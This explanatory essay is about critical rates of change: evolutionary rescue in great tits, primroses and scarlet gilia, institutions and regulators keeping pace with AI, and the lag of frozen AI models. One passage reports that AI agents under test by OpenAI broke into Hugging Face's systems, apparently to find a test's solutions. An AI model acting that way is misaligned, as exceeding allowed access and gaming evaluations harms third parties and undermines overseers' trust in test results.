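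Selection for earlier timing means that the shift so far has been useful but incomplete. Radchuk and colleagues also found that the strength of selection had not changed over the years. They took this to mean that the populations were following their optima at a constant lag, as in the basic moving-optimum model. They could therefore calculate the lag by multiplying the strength of selection by the width of selection, *V*, and compare it with the largest lag at which a population can replace itself.

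They had no estimates of *V* for their own populations, so they used values from a published collection for other species. The table shows how much the results depend on this choice. It uses their average strength of selection, 0.159, and a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per generation. *V* is in units of phenotypic variance.

| Width of selection, *V* | Lag implied by selection | Critical lag |
|---|---|---|
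| 5.6 (Wytham great tits) | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 10.0 |

The population is safe at the width measured at Wytham, but the same observed selection implies that it is shrinking if the width is 40 or more. Radchuk and colleagues likewise found that the lag exceeded the critical lag in 9 of 13 species, but only when they assumed large values of *V*.

For laying dates, the largest values are absurd. A lag of 15.9 standard deviations would be 86 days at Wytham, so the optimal date for birds that lay in late April would be in late January. Either the fitness curve for laying date is much narrower than this lag implies, or the observed selection has another cause besides the lag. For example, a well-fed female may lay earlier than a hungry one and raise more chicks regardless of when she lays. This would look like selection for early laying even in a perfectly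 timed population, and it would stay constant over the years.

The constant selection is therefore weak evidence of a settled lag. By the earlier calculation, the lag of the Wytham tits would take more than a century to settle, much longer than these studies lasted. Radchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on strong assumptions, including that heritability affects only the critical lag and plasticity affects only the actual lag.

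Radchuk and colleagues conclude that at least one of the species is practically certain to be at risk. They consider the probability that most of the species are at risk low but not negligible, which is more cautious than "most likely insufficient" in their title. Many of the species, such as great tits, blue tits and magpies, are common. If their lags exceeded the critical value, their numbers should be falling. Radchuk and colleagues suggest adding population growth to the data.

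They fear that forecasts for rare species would be worse. That may well be true, but biologists seldom have enough data on rare species to measure selection.

### One species, several limits

Vedder and colleagues' estimates of the rate of warming that great tits can survive differ by a factor of about 17, depending on whether they include plasticity. With plasticity, the Wytham population could adapt to spring temperatures rising by up to 0.47°C a year. Without it, the limit would be 0.028°C a year, slightly below the 0.030°C a year that climate models predicted for the area under high emissions.

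Both numbers come from the same formula. Evolution has to produce the full advance of 5.3 days per degree of warming without plasticity, but only the remaining 0.32 days per degree with plasticity.

That small difference is very uncertain. The standard errors of the two responses are about half a day each, so the difference is 0.32 ± 0.75 days. If the true difference were one standard error larger (1.07 days), the limit would fall from 0.47°C to 0.14°C a year, and if it were two standard errors larger (1.8 days), to about 0.08°C. All these limits halve if selection acts only on females. Even then, the birds could survive the predicted warming. Vedder and colleagues repeated their calculation 100,000 times with random errors in the measurements, and the limit fell below 0.030°C in only 0.1% of the runs, compared with 60% without plasticity.

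The calculation shows that the Wytham tits need very little genetic change as long as their cue remains reliable. The figure of 0.47°C a year is not a realistic forecast, because it would make springs 19°C warmer after 40 years. Vedder and colleagues assume that birds, caterpillars and oaks would all keep responding as they do now, and they warn that this may not hold outside the range of temperatures observed so far.

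The cue is less reliable in the Netherlands. Vedder and colleagues attribute the more pessimistic results of Phillip Gienapp and colleagues' model of Dutch great tits to weaker plasticity and selection there, and to more extreme climate scenarios, with warming of up to 0.067°C a year. But critical rates leave out the effect of crowding that has so far protected Dutch numbers from the mismatch, so they may exaggerate the immediate danger.

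Models based only on laying dates also leave out some of the birds' plasticity. *Incubation behavior adjustments, driven by ambient temperature variation, improve synchrony* reports that great tits adjust their incubation in response to temperature up to hatching. This brings hatching closer to the caterpillar peak, so a female that has laid too early or too late can still partly correct the timing.

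Pagel and colleagues are less confident about the Wytham birds. They point out that the variance in laying dates has roughly halved in 60 years, which they see as a possible sign of strong selection. But estimates of the heritability of laying date in great tits are all below 0.2. Even if selection had removed every heritable difference between the birds, the total variance would have fallen by less than a fifth, so most of the decline must have another cause. López-Idiáquez and colleagues conclude from data on more than 12,000 breeding attempts that selection is keeping the population near its optimum.

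### Projections for two plants

For plants, biologists can measure genetic variance through controlled crosses and then calculate how long a given change would take. Mattila, Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *The potential for evolutionary rescue in an Arctic seashore plant*, did this for an endangered subspecies of the Siberian primrose. The subspecies has a northern variety on the Arctic coast of Norway and a southern one in Finland, several hundred kilometres away. In an earlier transplant experiment, southern plants did better than northern ones even at the northern edge of the range. This suggests that the northern plants already lag behind their climate, and the comparison doesn't require knowing the exact optimum.

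Mattila and colleagues estimated how long the northern plants would need to evolve the leaves and flowers of the southern ones. Under very strong selection, where a 1% longer leaf gives a plant 1% more offspring, leaf length would take 29 generations and flower width 80. Under the strength of selection that researchers typically measure in plants, they would take 76 and 217 generations.

Within 70 to 140 years, summers at the northern site will probably be as warm as they used to be at the southern site. A primrose generation takes 3.6 years in open meadows and 7.4 years in overgrown ones, so the plants have between 9 and 39 generations to adapt. The leaves could therefore evolve in time only if warming is slow, selection is very strong and the plants grow in open habitat. The flowers could not evolve in time in any of these scenarios, which could matter if warming changes which insects pollinate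 them.

The calculation does not include whether the population could replace itself in the meantime. It also uses the genetic variance of the southern plants, because too few northern plants flowered for crosses. Leaf length is also highly plastic. The southern plants grew in a greenhouse and their offspring in an outdoor shade tent, where the offspring's leaves grew nearly twice as long as their parents'. The change in growing conditions thus had about as large an effect as the difference between north and south. If warming has a similar effect on northern plants, their leaves may need much less genetic change than the calculation assumes. The flowers were less plastic, and slightly smaller outdoors.

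Campbell, Powers and Kipness (2025), in *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population*, modeled population size in a study of scarlet gilia, a wildflower of the Rocky Mountains, and its hybrids with a close relative. Snow there melts about 0.2 days earlier each year, which leaves the plants short of water in summer. Plants with thicker leaves lose less water, and over 12 years of measurements they were more likely to survive to flower.

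However, selection on leaf thickness is weak, and the trait's heritability is only 0.10. The predicted evolutionary response averages about 1.2% of a standard deviation per five-year generation. In the model, a hybrid population of 200 plants would fall below two plants in 2138 with evolution, only ten years later than without it.

The plants also grow thicker leaves in years when the snow melts early. When Campbell and colleagues added this plasticity to their model, the hybrid population never fell below ten plants and began to grow again in 2202. With random variation in births, deaths and snowmelt, it survived in 60% of the runs. A nearby population of pure scarlet gilia died out in the model even with plasticity, although it is growing now and the hybrid population is shrinking. Current growth would therefore be a poor guide to which population will last longer.

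The difference between the two populations depends on how selection changes as the snow melts earlier, which Campbell and colleagues could estimate only roughly. In the hybrids, selection for thick leaves seemed to get stronger with early snowmelt, but the relationship was not statistically significant. In the pure population it got weaker. The model extends both relationships, as well as the plastic response, far beyond the conditions the researchers observed. It also includes only one trait, so evolution in roots or flowering time might improve the plants' chances. The monkeyflower study, by contrast, measured how whole populations recovered, whatever traits were involved.

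### Short-lived and long-lived species

Generation time and plasticity have the largest effects on these estimates. Vedder and colleagues found that, across 13 bird species, the maximum yearly growth rate is roughly 0.92 divided by the generation time in years. Combining this relationship with the genetic variance and selection measured at Wytham gives the fastest warming that other birds could survive, in degrees per year:

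| Generation time | No plasticity | Plasticity supplies half | Plasticity supplies 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.45 |
| 5 years | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.19 |
| 10 years | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 20 years | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

At a warming rate of 0.030°C a year, a bird with a two-year generation time is close to the limit even without plasticity, and safe if plasticity supplies half of the change. A bird with a ten-year generation time could survive only if plasticity supplied more than about 80% of the change. Vedder and colleagues think most species fall between no plasticity and the close match at Wytham. They cite British records in which predators and other secondary consumers advanced their timing only about half as fast as the plants and plant-eaters below them in the food chain.

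Field evidence supports cautious optimism for short-lived species. If their timing has to shift by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, a species with a two-year generation time has to shift by 0.02 per generation, which is within even Pagel and colleagues' low limit. Birds also have considerable plasticity in when they breed. But this optimism applies to the average shift in spring timing. A species may fare worse where its food supply shifts faster or its cue becomes unreliable, and traits such as heat tolerance may be less plastic.

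For a species with a generation time of ten years, the same shift is 0.1 standard deviations per generation, well above that limit. Pagel and colleagues expect problems for most species with generation times of more than three or four years. Their reasoning holds if plasticity is weak, but biologists know less about plasticity in long-lived species, which may have evolved stronger plasticity because they cannot adapt genetically to changes within a lifetime. None of these studies has observed a long-lived population die out because its optimum moved too fast, so the evidence that long-lived species face a greater risk comes from models and measured generation times.

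## Can human institutions keep pace with AI-driven change?

Legislatures, courts and regulators also have to follow a moving target. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that it now changes the world faster than such institutions can adjust. The theory of the critical rate suggests a way to state this fear as an argument:

1. AI keeps changing which rules and practices would work best.
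2. Institutions correct their rules and practices at a limited speed.
3. An institution whose rules are too far from what would work best stops doing its job.
4. So there is a speed of AI-driven change above which institutions fail.

A hypothetical regulator shows how the conclusion could follow. Suppose the best rules move by one unit a year, and the regulator closes the gap between them and its own rules at a rate of 20% a year. The gap settles at 5 units, where the regulator's rules move as fast as the best rules. If the regulator can function with a gap of up to 8 units, its critical rate is 20% of 8, or 1.6 units a year. If the best rules start moving at 2 units a year, the gap grows towards 10 and passes 8 after about four and a half years.

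Nobody has measured these quantities for a real institution, and a single number may not be able to describe how far a body of law is from the best one. The argument may still be broadly right, but that depends on how human practices change.

### When copying stops working

Anthropologists have developed a theory of cultural change. People acquire most of their practices by copying others, which takes little effort but can spread outdated behaviour. Working out the right practice alone takes more effort but accounts for current conditions. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked which of the two would prevail in a changing environment.

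A simple version of his model has a critical rate of change. Suppose the right practice is worth 1, working it out uses up 0.2 of that value, and copying a random member of the previous generation uses up none. In each generation, conditions may change and make every old practice worthless. People who work things out always end up with 0.8. A lone copier among them gets the right practice unless conditions have just changed, so copying does better on average only if the chance of change in each generation is below 20%.

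| Chance of change per generation | Share of copiers once neither type does better | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 79% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.8 |
| 15% | 29% | 0.8 |
| 20% or more | none | 0.8 |

The last column shows Rogers' paradox. Copiers do well while they are rare, but as they spread, they increasingly copy each other. They stop spreading once they do no better than everyone else, so the group gains nothing from copying. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* compares a population of copiers to a herd that stampedes because one jumpy wildebeest bolted. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* derives the paradox for a game in which the value of each option changes over time. In that game, the copiers' payoff falls towards zero as their share of the population grows.

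Above the critical rate in this model, people stop copying and go back to working things out for themselves, and the population survives. A court without a useful precedent can likewise hear experts and reason from general principles, which takes longer but still produces a judgment. A population that keeps copying anyway is in danger, because after the next change nobody has the right practice to copy.

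Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in *Why does culture increase human adaptability?* (1995) that culture can escape the paradox and benefit the whole group if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. People might, for example, copy first and work things out only if the copied practice fails. In the example above, everyone would then have the right practice and would lose 0.2 to learning only after a change. If conditions changed in one generation out of ten, the average payoff would be 0.98. If they changed in every generation, it would be 0.8, the same as for people who never copy.

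This works only if people notice that a practice has failed. Engineers learn that a building code is inadequate when a building collapses. If a safety test misses a dangerous ability in an AI system, people may not find out until someone uses that ability. The quality of feedback may therefore matter as much to institutions as the speed of change.

It also matters whom people copy. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* starts from the anthropologist Margaret Mead's suggestion that societies value their elders' knowledge when change is slow and turn to younger people when it is fast, because the elders learned under conditions that no longer hold. Courts that follow precedent are like people who learn from their elders.

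### How fast culture changes

Researchers have long assumed that culture evolves faster than animals' bodies. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) tested this by comparing 573 rates of change in artefact traits, such as the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of longhouses, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Over one year, the typical artefact trait changed by 2.2% and the typical animal trait by about 1.5%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%.

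People can improve a tool on purpose and teach the improvement to anyone, while genes pass only from parents to offspring. But people also conform and punish those who break norms, which can slow change. Japanese smiths, for example, made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

These results only weakly support the premise that institutions change at a limited speed. Perreault measured how fast artefacts changed, which may be much slower than they could have changed under pressure. He also suspects that archaeologists miss the fastest changes, because they often can't distinguish such changes from the arrival of a new people. He considers it unclear how far the results extend to social norms, institutions or political structures.

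In his data, cultural rates look faster over shorter periods, as rates in wild populations do, partly because reversals and standstills average out over time. By his fitted line, an artefact seems to change 16 times as fast when archaeologists compare it across one year as across a century. People usually quote AI progress over months and legal change over years or decades, so the gap between their speeds may look larger than it is.

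### The gap between technology and rules

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the gap between technology and institutions. He argued that linked parts of a culture change at unequal rates, which leaves them badly adjusted to each other for a time. His classic example, according to *Cultural Lag*, was the time road builders needed to adapt to the speed of the car. Technology usually changes first, but Ogburn also cited India in the early years of Buddhism, where religion changed first and other parts of the culture followed.

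Ogburn expected inventions to accumulate roughly exponentially because each one adds to the stock of elements that later inventors can combine, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains. His theory implies that institutions will fall further and further behind unless they speed up too.

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective. This is a serious problem for the analogy with biology. Biologists can, at least in principle, find the optimum for a great tit by counting surviving chicks, but people disagree about what a well-adjusted institution is. Someone who complains that copyright law lags behind AI may simply want a different law.

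Legal scholars apply a similar idea to regulation. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes the "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* describes how this leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. According to the same chapter, legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down.

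Regulators often have good reasons to wait. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* points out that a new technology may fail, wasting the effort of regulating it, and that early rules may prove too strict or too lax. Populations face a similar risk when they evolve in response to random environmental fluctuations.

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the same reason for the cautious policies that his AI company, Anthropic, supported until recently. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks of AI would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By the time the essay appeared, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and he worried that policymakers' early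 steps were at least a year behind the technology.

### Ten doublings under one law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems were mostly due to start two years later, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

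The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the first postponed duties start forty months later, in December 2027. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of this length at roughly four months. If that pace continues, the length will double ten times over the forty months, to about a thousand times what it was at the start. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's earlier estimate for 2019–2025, it would grow to about 50 times what it was.

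These figures measure change in AI, not the gap between the Act and a good rule, which may have grown a lot or hardly at all. A duty to have a person oversee an automated hiring system may be just as sensible after ten doublings, but a rule based on the computing power used to train a model may become outdated much sooner. The Act contains a threshold of this kind for general-purpose models, and the European Commission can adjust it without a new law.

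The postponement also shows how much one institution's speed can vary. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's first draft into a law in force, and about eight months to set new dates for the high-risk duties after a postponement was proposed. Postponing a duty is easier than writing one, but a legislature can evidently move much faster than usual when enough of its members want to.

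### What it means for an institution to fail

In the biological models, a population starts to shrink when its members leave, on average, fewer than one surviving offspring each. Institutions have no equivalent threshold. An agency with badly outdated rules may keep its staff and budget for decades and still do part of its job well. Marchant's pacing problem describes laws that work badly or leave gaps rather than institutional collapse.

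An overloaded agency comes closer to a true threshold. If an agency can decide 50 applications a year, its queue stays short when 45 arrive each year, but when 60 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a year and applicants wait longer and longer. Amodei similarly thinks that AI will produce so many drug candidates that the regulatory system will jam. A candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through that system in the United States or Europe.

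In this case the agency would fail because of its caseload, even if its rules were as good as ever. Unlike a bird population, which cannot decide to have more genetic variance, the agency could raise its own limit by hiring reviewers or, as Amodei proposes, by accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests.

Some institutions fail at some tasks when change is too fast. But institutions have many separate limits, most of which people can shift, and there is little reason to expect a single speed of change at which institutions in general break down.

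### Faster change or weaker correction

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At that pace, the 25 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the entry into force of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take two and a half years. If the invented regulator's target suddenly moved ten times as fast, the regulator's gap would pass the 8-unit limit in about four months.

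This scenario depends on AI speeding up technology much more than it speeds up government. Officials can also use AI to draft rules or analyse evidence. But government is slow in large part because people with different interests have to negotiate, and it's hard to see how AI would make that ten times as fast.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, warns that people could lose influence even if no AI system seizes power. States and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens.

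In the example, this would mean that the regulator closes less of its gap each year. If it closed only 5%, its critical rate would fall from 1.6 to 0.4 units a year, and the regulator would still fail even if the speed of change were halved from 1 to 0.5. So if Kulveit and colleagues are right, slowing AI would give people more time, but they would still have to find another way to keep institutions accountable.

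In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than the growth of AI's capabilities. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals and banks have to test a new system, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on it. On this view, institutions partly set the pace of the change they have to adapt to. For example, a regulator that hasn't approved an AI system for diagnosis doesn't yet have to deal with its use in thousands of hospitals.

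The argument is convincing where someone has to choose to adopt AI, but it's much weaker where others can use AI against people who haven't adopted it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the solutions to a test. Hugging Face could not have kept them out by being more cautious about adopting AI. Slow adoption therefore protects medicine or employment law more than it protects computer security.

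### Foresight and copying between institutions

Natural selection responds only to present conditions, but legislators can write rules for conditions they expect. If the hypothetical regulator could anticipate half of its target's movement, the gap between its rules and the target would settle at half the size, and its critical rate would double to 3.2 units a year. Foresight enters the formula in the same way as plasticity and has the same weakness, because a bad forecast moves rules in the wrong direction, just as a misleading cue does with an organism's traits. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, published in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

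In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that societies should prepare deliberately. As an AI capability becomes cheaper to build, it gets harder to control who has it. They therefore want societies to reduce the harm it does once it has spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that a dangerous capability usually appears first at a few leading companies and spreads later, as it becomes cheaper. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when people know what is coming and can strengthen their defences. This puts them in a much better position than a population whose optimum moves without warning.

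The buffer's usefulness depends on its length. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American AI companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Software companies can fix many security flaws in that time. The US Congress can take several years to act, by Amodei's account, so new laws would often come too late unless legislators had prepared them beforehand.

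Institutions can also copy each other without waiting for a new generation. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require AI developers to be more transparent, and Illinois followed in early 2026. Rogers' model shows the risk of copying without checking the results. If every state copied California's law this way, any mistake in it would spread as easily as a good idea.

A federal law that stopped states from making their own rules would remove the variation between them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes such a broad ban and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with him about the most advanced AI. Their reasons are mainly about safety, but different state laws would also show which rules work.

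Institutions have no generation time. A company can change a policy overnight, an agency may need a year, and a constitution may stay the same for a century. Unlike a population in the moving-optimum model, which cannot catch up once it has fallen too far behind, an institution that is far behind can catch up in one jump, as when legislators rewrite old rules within months of a disaster. But this helps little if people cannot recover from the disaster that prompts the change.

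### Attempts to slow AI down

People build AI, so unlike great tits facing earlier springs, they could slow the change they have to adapt to. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask for a pause. It says that these tools don't exist yet, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

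This pressure resembles the selection that leads to evolutionary suicide, where a variant spreads because it outcompetes its neighbours, even though everyone ends up worse off. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and hardly changes the overall pace. The signatories also disagreed. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

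Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In 2023, he had thought this made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and eventually governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

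Several competitors agreed with him. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

The American and Chinese governments rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The opinion piece points out that Amodei combined his call with tighter export controls, so a slowdown that included China would freeze the race while the United States was ahead. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, they agreed on a line of communication for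 AI emergencies but not on a slowdown.

Some AI companies have voluntarily slowed their own development. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and lets the government block dangerous models.

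OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* criticizes the proposal for not specifying where the first threshold would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

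Anthropic's delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if Anthropic let them publish the dates.

There is little sign yet that the pace has fallen. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR published this estimate before Anthropic announced the delay, so it does not measure the delay's effect.

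The best available figures come from a model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much each measure would delay the point at which AI fully automates AI research and the point at which it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay until AI automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
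| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so most progress continues. All these numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement.

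The regulator example shows another reason why a lasting slowdown helps more than a single delay. If the regulator's target stood still for six weeks, the gap would shrink from 5 units to 4.9 and then slowly grow back. If the target permanently moved 10% more slowly, the gap would settle at 4.5.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time people need. Amodei believes an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. By his estimates, even the waiting period Amodei wants to make law would provide less than half a year of extra time.

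## AI behaviour selected under past conditions when conditions keep changing

AI systems also have to keep up with changing conditions, such as updates to the software libraries that coding assistants use. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared the documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, in October 2024 and October 2025. The main collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, while the JavaScript collection stayed about the same size. A coding assistant trained on the 2024 text may keep recommending methods that LangChain's developers have since dropped.

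Selected behaviour is behaviour an AI system shows because training, or the choices of developers and users, favoured it under past conditions. Training adjusts a single model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the model's score and makes it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Developers and users, by contrast, choose among finished models when they decide which to release, copy or keep using.

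Choosing among models is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because it requires several variants and favours some over others. Gradient descent needs only one model and doesn't depend on a better variant appearing by chance. But both processes rely on information about what worked in the past.

### How far a frozen model falls behind

Developers almost always train a neural network first and then hold its weights constant while people use it, as Dohare and colleagues (2024) note in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Suppose the best behaviour drifts by *k* units a month, the training data are *d* months old when the model comes out, and the developer replaces the model every *T* months. After *t* months in use, the model lags by *k*(*d* + *t*). The average of the squared lag over the model's time in use is

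$$k^2\left(d^2 + dT + \frac{T^2}{3}\right)$$

Squaring the lag makes this error comparable to the lag load, which also grows with the square of the distance from the optimum. The next table uses invented values and a drift of 0.1 units a month.

| Age of data at release (months) | Time between releases (months) | Mean squared error | Lag just before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
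| 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.28 | 1.8 |

Releasing models twice as often cuts the error almost in half, but completely up-to-date data would cut it by more than two thirds. With data three months old, a developer who released a new model every day would still have an error of 0.09.

The calculation applies when the best behaviour keeps moving in one direction. If it moves randomly, the squared error grows in proportion to time rather than to time squared. Halving the release interval from six months to three then reduces the error by only a quarter. A model that can look up current documents, or adjust to what a user tells it during a conversation, has something like an organism's plasticity. If this supplies 80% of the required change, the squared error falls by 96%.

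### Which behaviour goes out of date

Language models perform worse as the world changes after their training. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared the years of models' training text with the years of their test text. The models did best on text from years close to their training year, and worse on text written after that year than on text written before it. In the simple formula, the direction makes no difference. A likely reason for the asymmetry is that people keep writing about past events, whereas older text can't describe later ones.

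*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier research in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about the period after their release. The newer model can still be the better choice despite its faster decline. If a newer model starts at 90 points and loses two a month, while an older one starts at 70 and loses one, the newer model stays ahead for 20 months.

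Some of the measured decline may have little to do with a changing world. *Test of Time* (2025) made two kinds of test from the same scientific papers. Models did visibly worse on fill-in-the-gap questions taken directly from the text when the papers appeared after their training data ended, but they showed no such decline on multi-step questions that a language model had written from the papers. The study attributes the difference to rewriting, which it says makes the material unrecognisable even to a model that has trained on the paper. If so, the decline on the first test partly reflects how well models remember familiar sentences. The second test gives no sign that reasoning skills fade within months, though it doesn't prove that they stay valid.

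Facts about who holds an office change abruptly. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fact as drifted if the correct answer has changed since the model's training data ended. One example is a version of Llama 2 whose data end in September 2022, checked against records from April 2026. If 1% of such facts change each month, about 6% will be out of date on average during the life of the first model in the table. A single drift rate for a whole model therefore averages over many behaviours, most of which may still be right while a few are completely wrong.

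### Learning while conditions move

A system can also keep learning while people use it. In the simplest case, it makes regular observations of the best behaviour and each time moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest one. This fraction is the step size, η. If the best behaviour moves by *k* between updates, the lag changes according to

$$L_{t+1} = (1-\eta)L_t + k$$

and settles at *k*/η. This is the equation for a population that follows a moving optimum, with η in place of σg²/*V*.

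A large step keeps the lag small, but it also makes the learner follow random errors in its observations. If these errors have a variance of σ², they add about ησ²/2 to the squared error:

$$E = \frac{k^2}{\eta^2} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}$$

With *k* = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the two parts add up as follows:

| Step size, η | Squared lag | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.26 |
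| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 0.074 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The best step size and the smallest possible error are

$$\eta^* = \left(\frac{4k^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad E^* = 3\left(\frac{k\sigma^2}{4}\right)^{2/3}$$

If conditions change eight times as fast, the best step size and the resulting error both become four times as large. In the example, the error rises from 0.055 to 0.22. A learner that kept its old step size of 0.074 would have an error of about 1.2. Populations face the same compromise between following a trend and ignoring random fluctuation, but a developer can choose a learner's step size.

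Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, derive the same two terms for gradient descent. The best step size also depends on the cube root of the squared drift divided by the noise variance. When drift is small compared with noise, they recommend starting with large steps and gradually shrinking them to the best size. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a related problem.

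Many training methods also use momentum, which moves the weights along an average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging smooths out noise, but with the common momentum setting of 0.9, those gradients are on average nine updates old. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that when drift matters more than noise, momentum unavoidably makes it harder to track the optimum, because old gradients point to where the optimum used to be. Their experiments, including one with a small neural network, showed the same effect. The proof covers only problems with a single, bowl-shaped optimum, so it does not show how much momentum harms a large language model.

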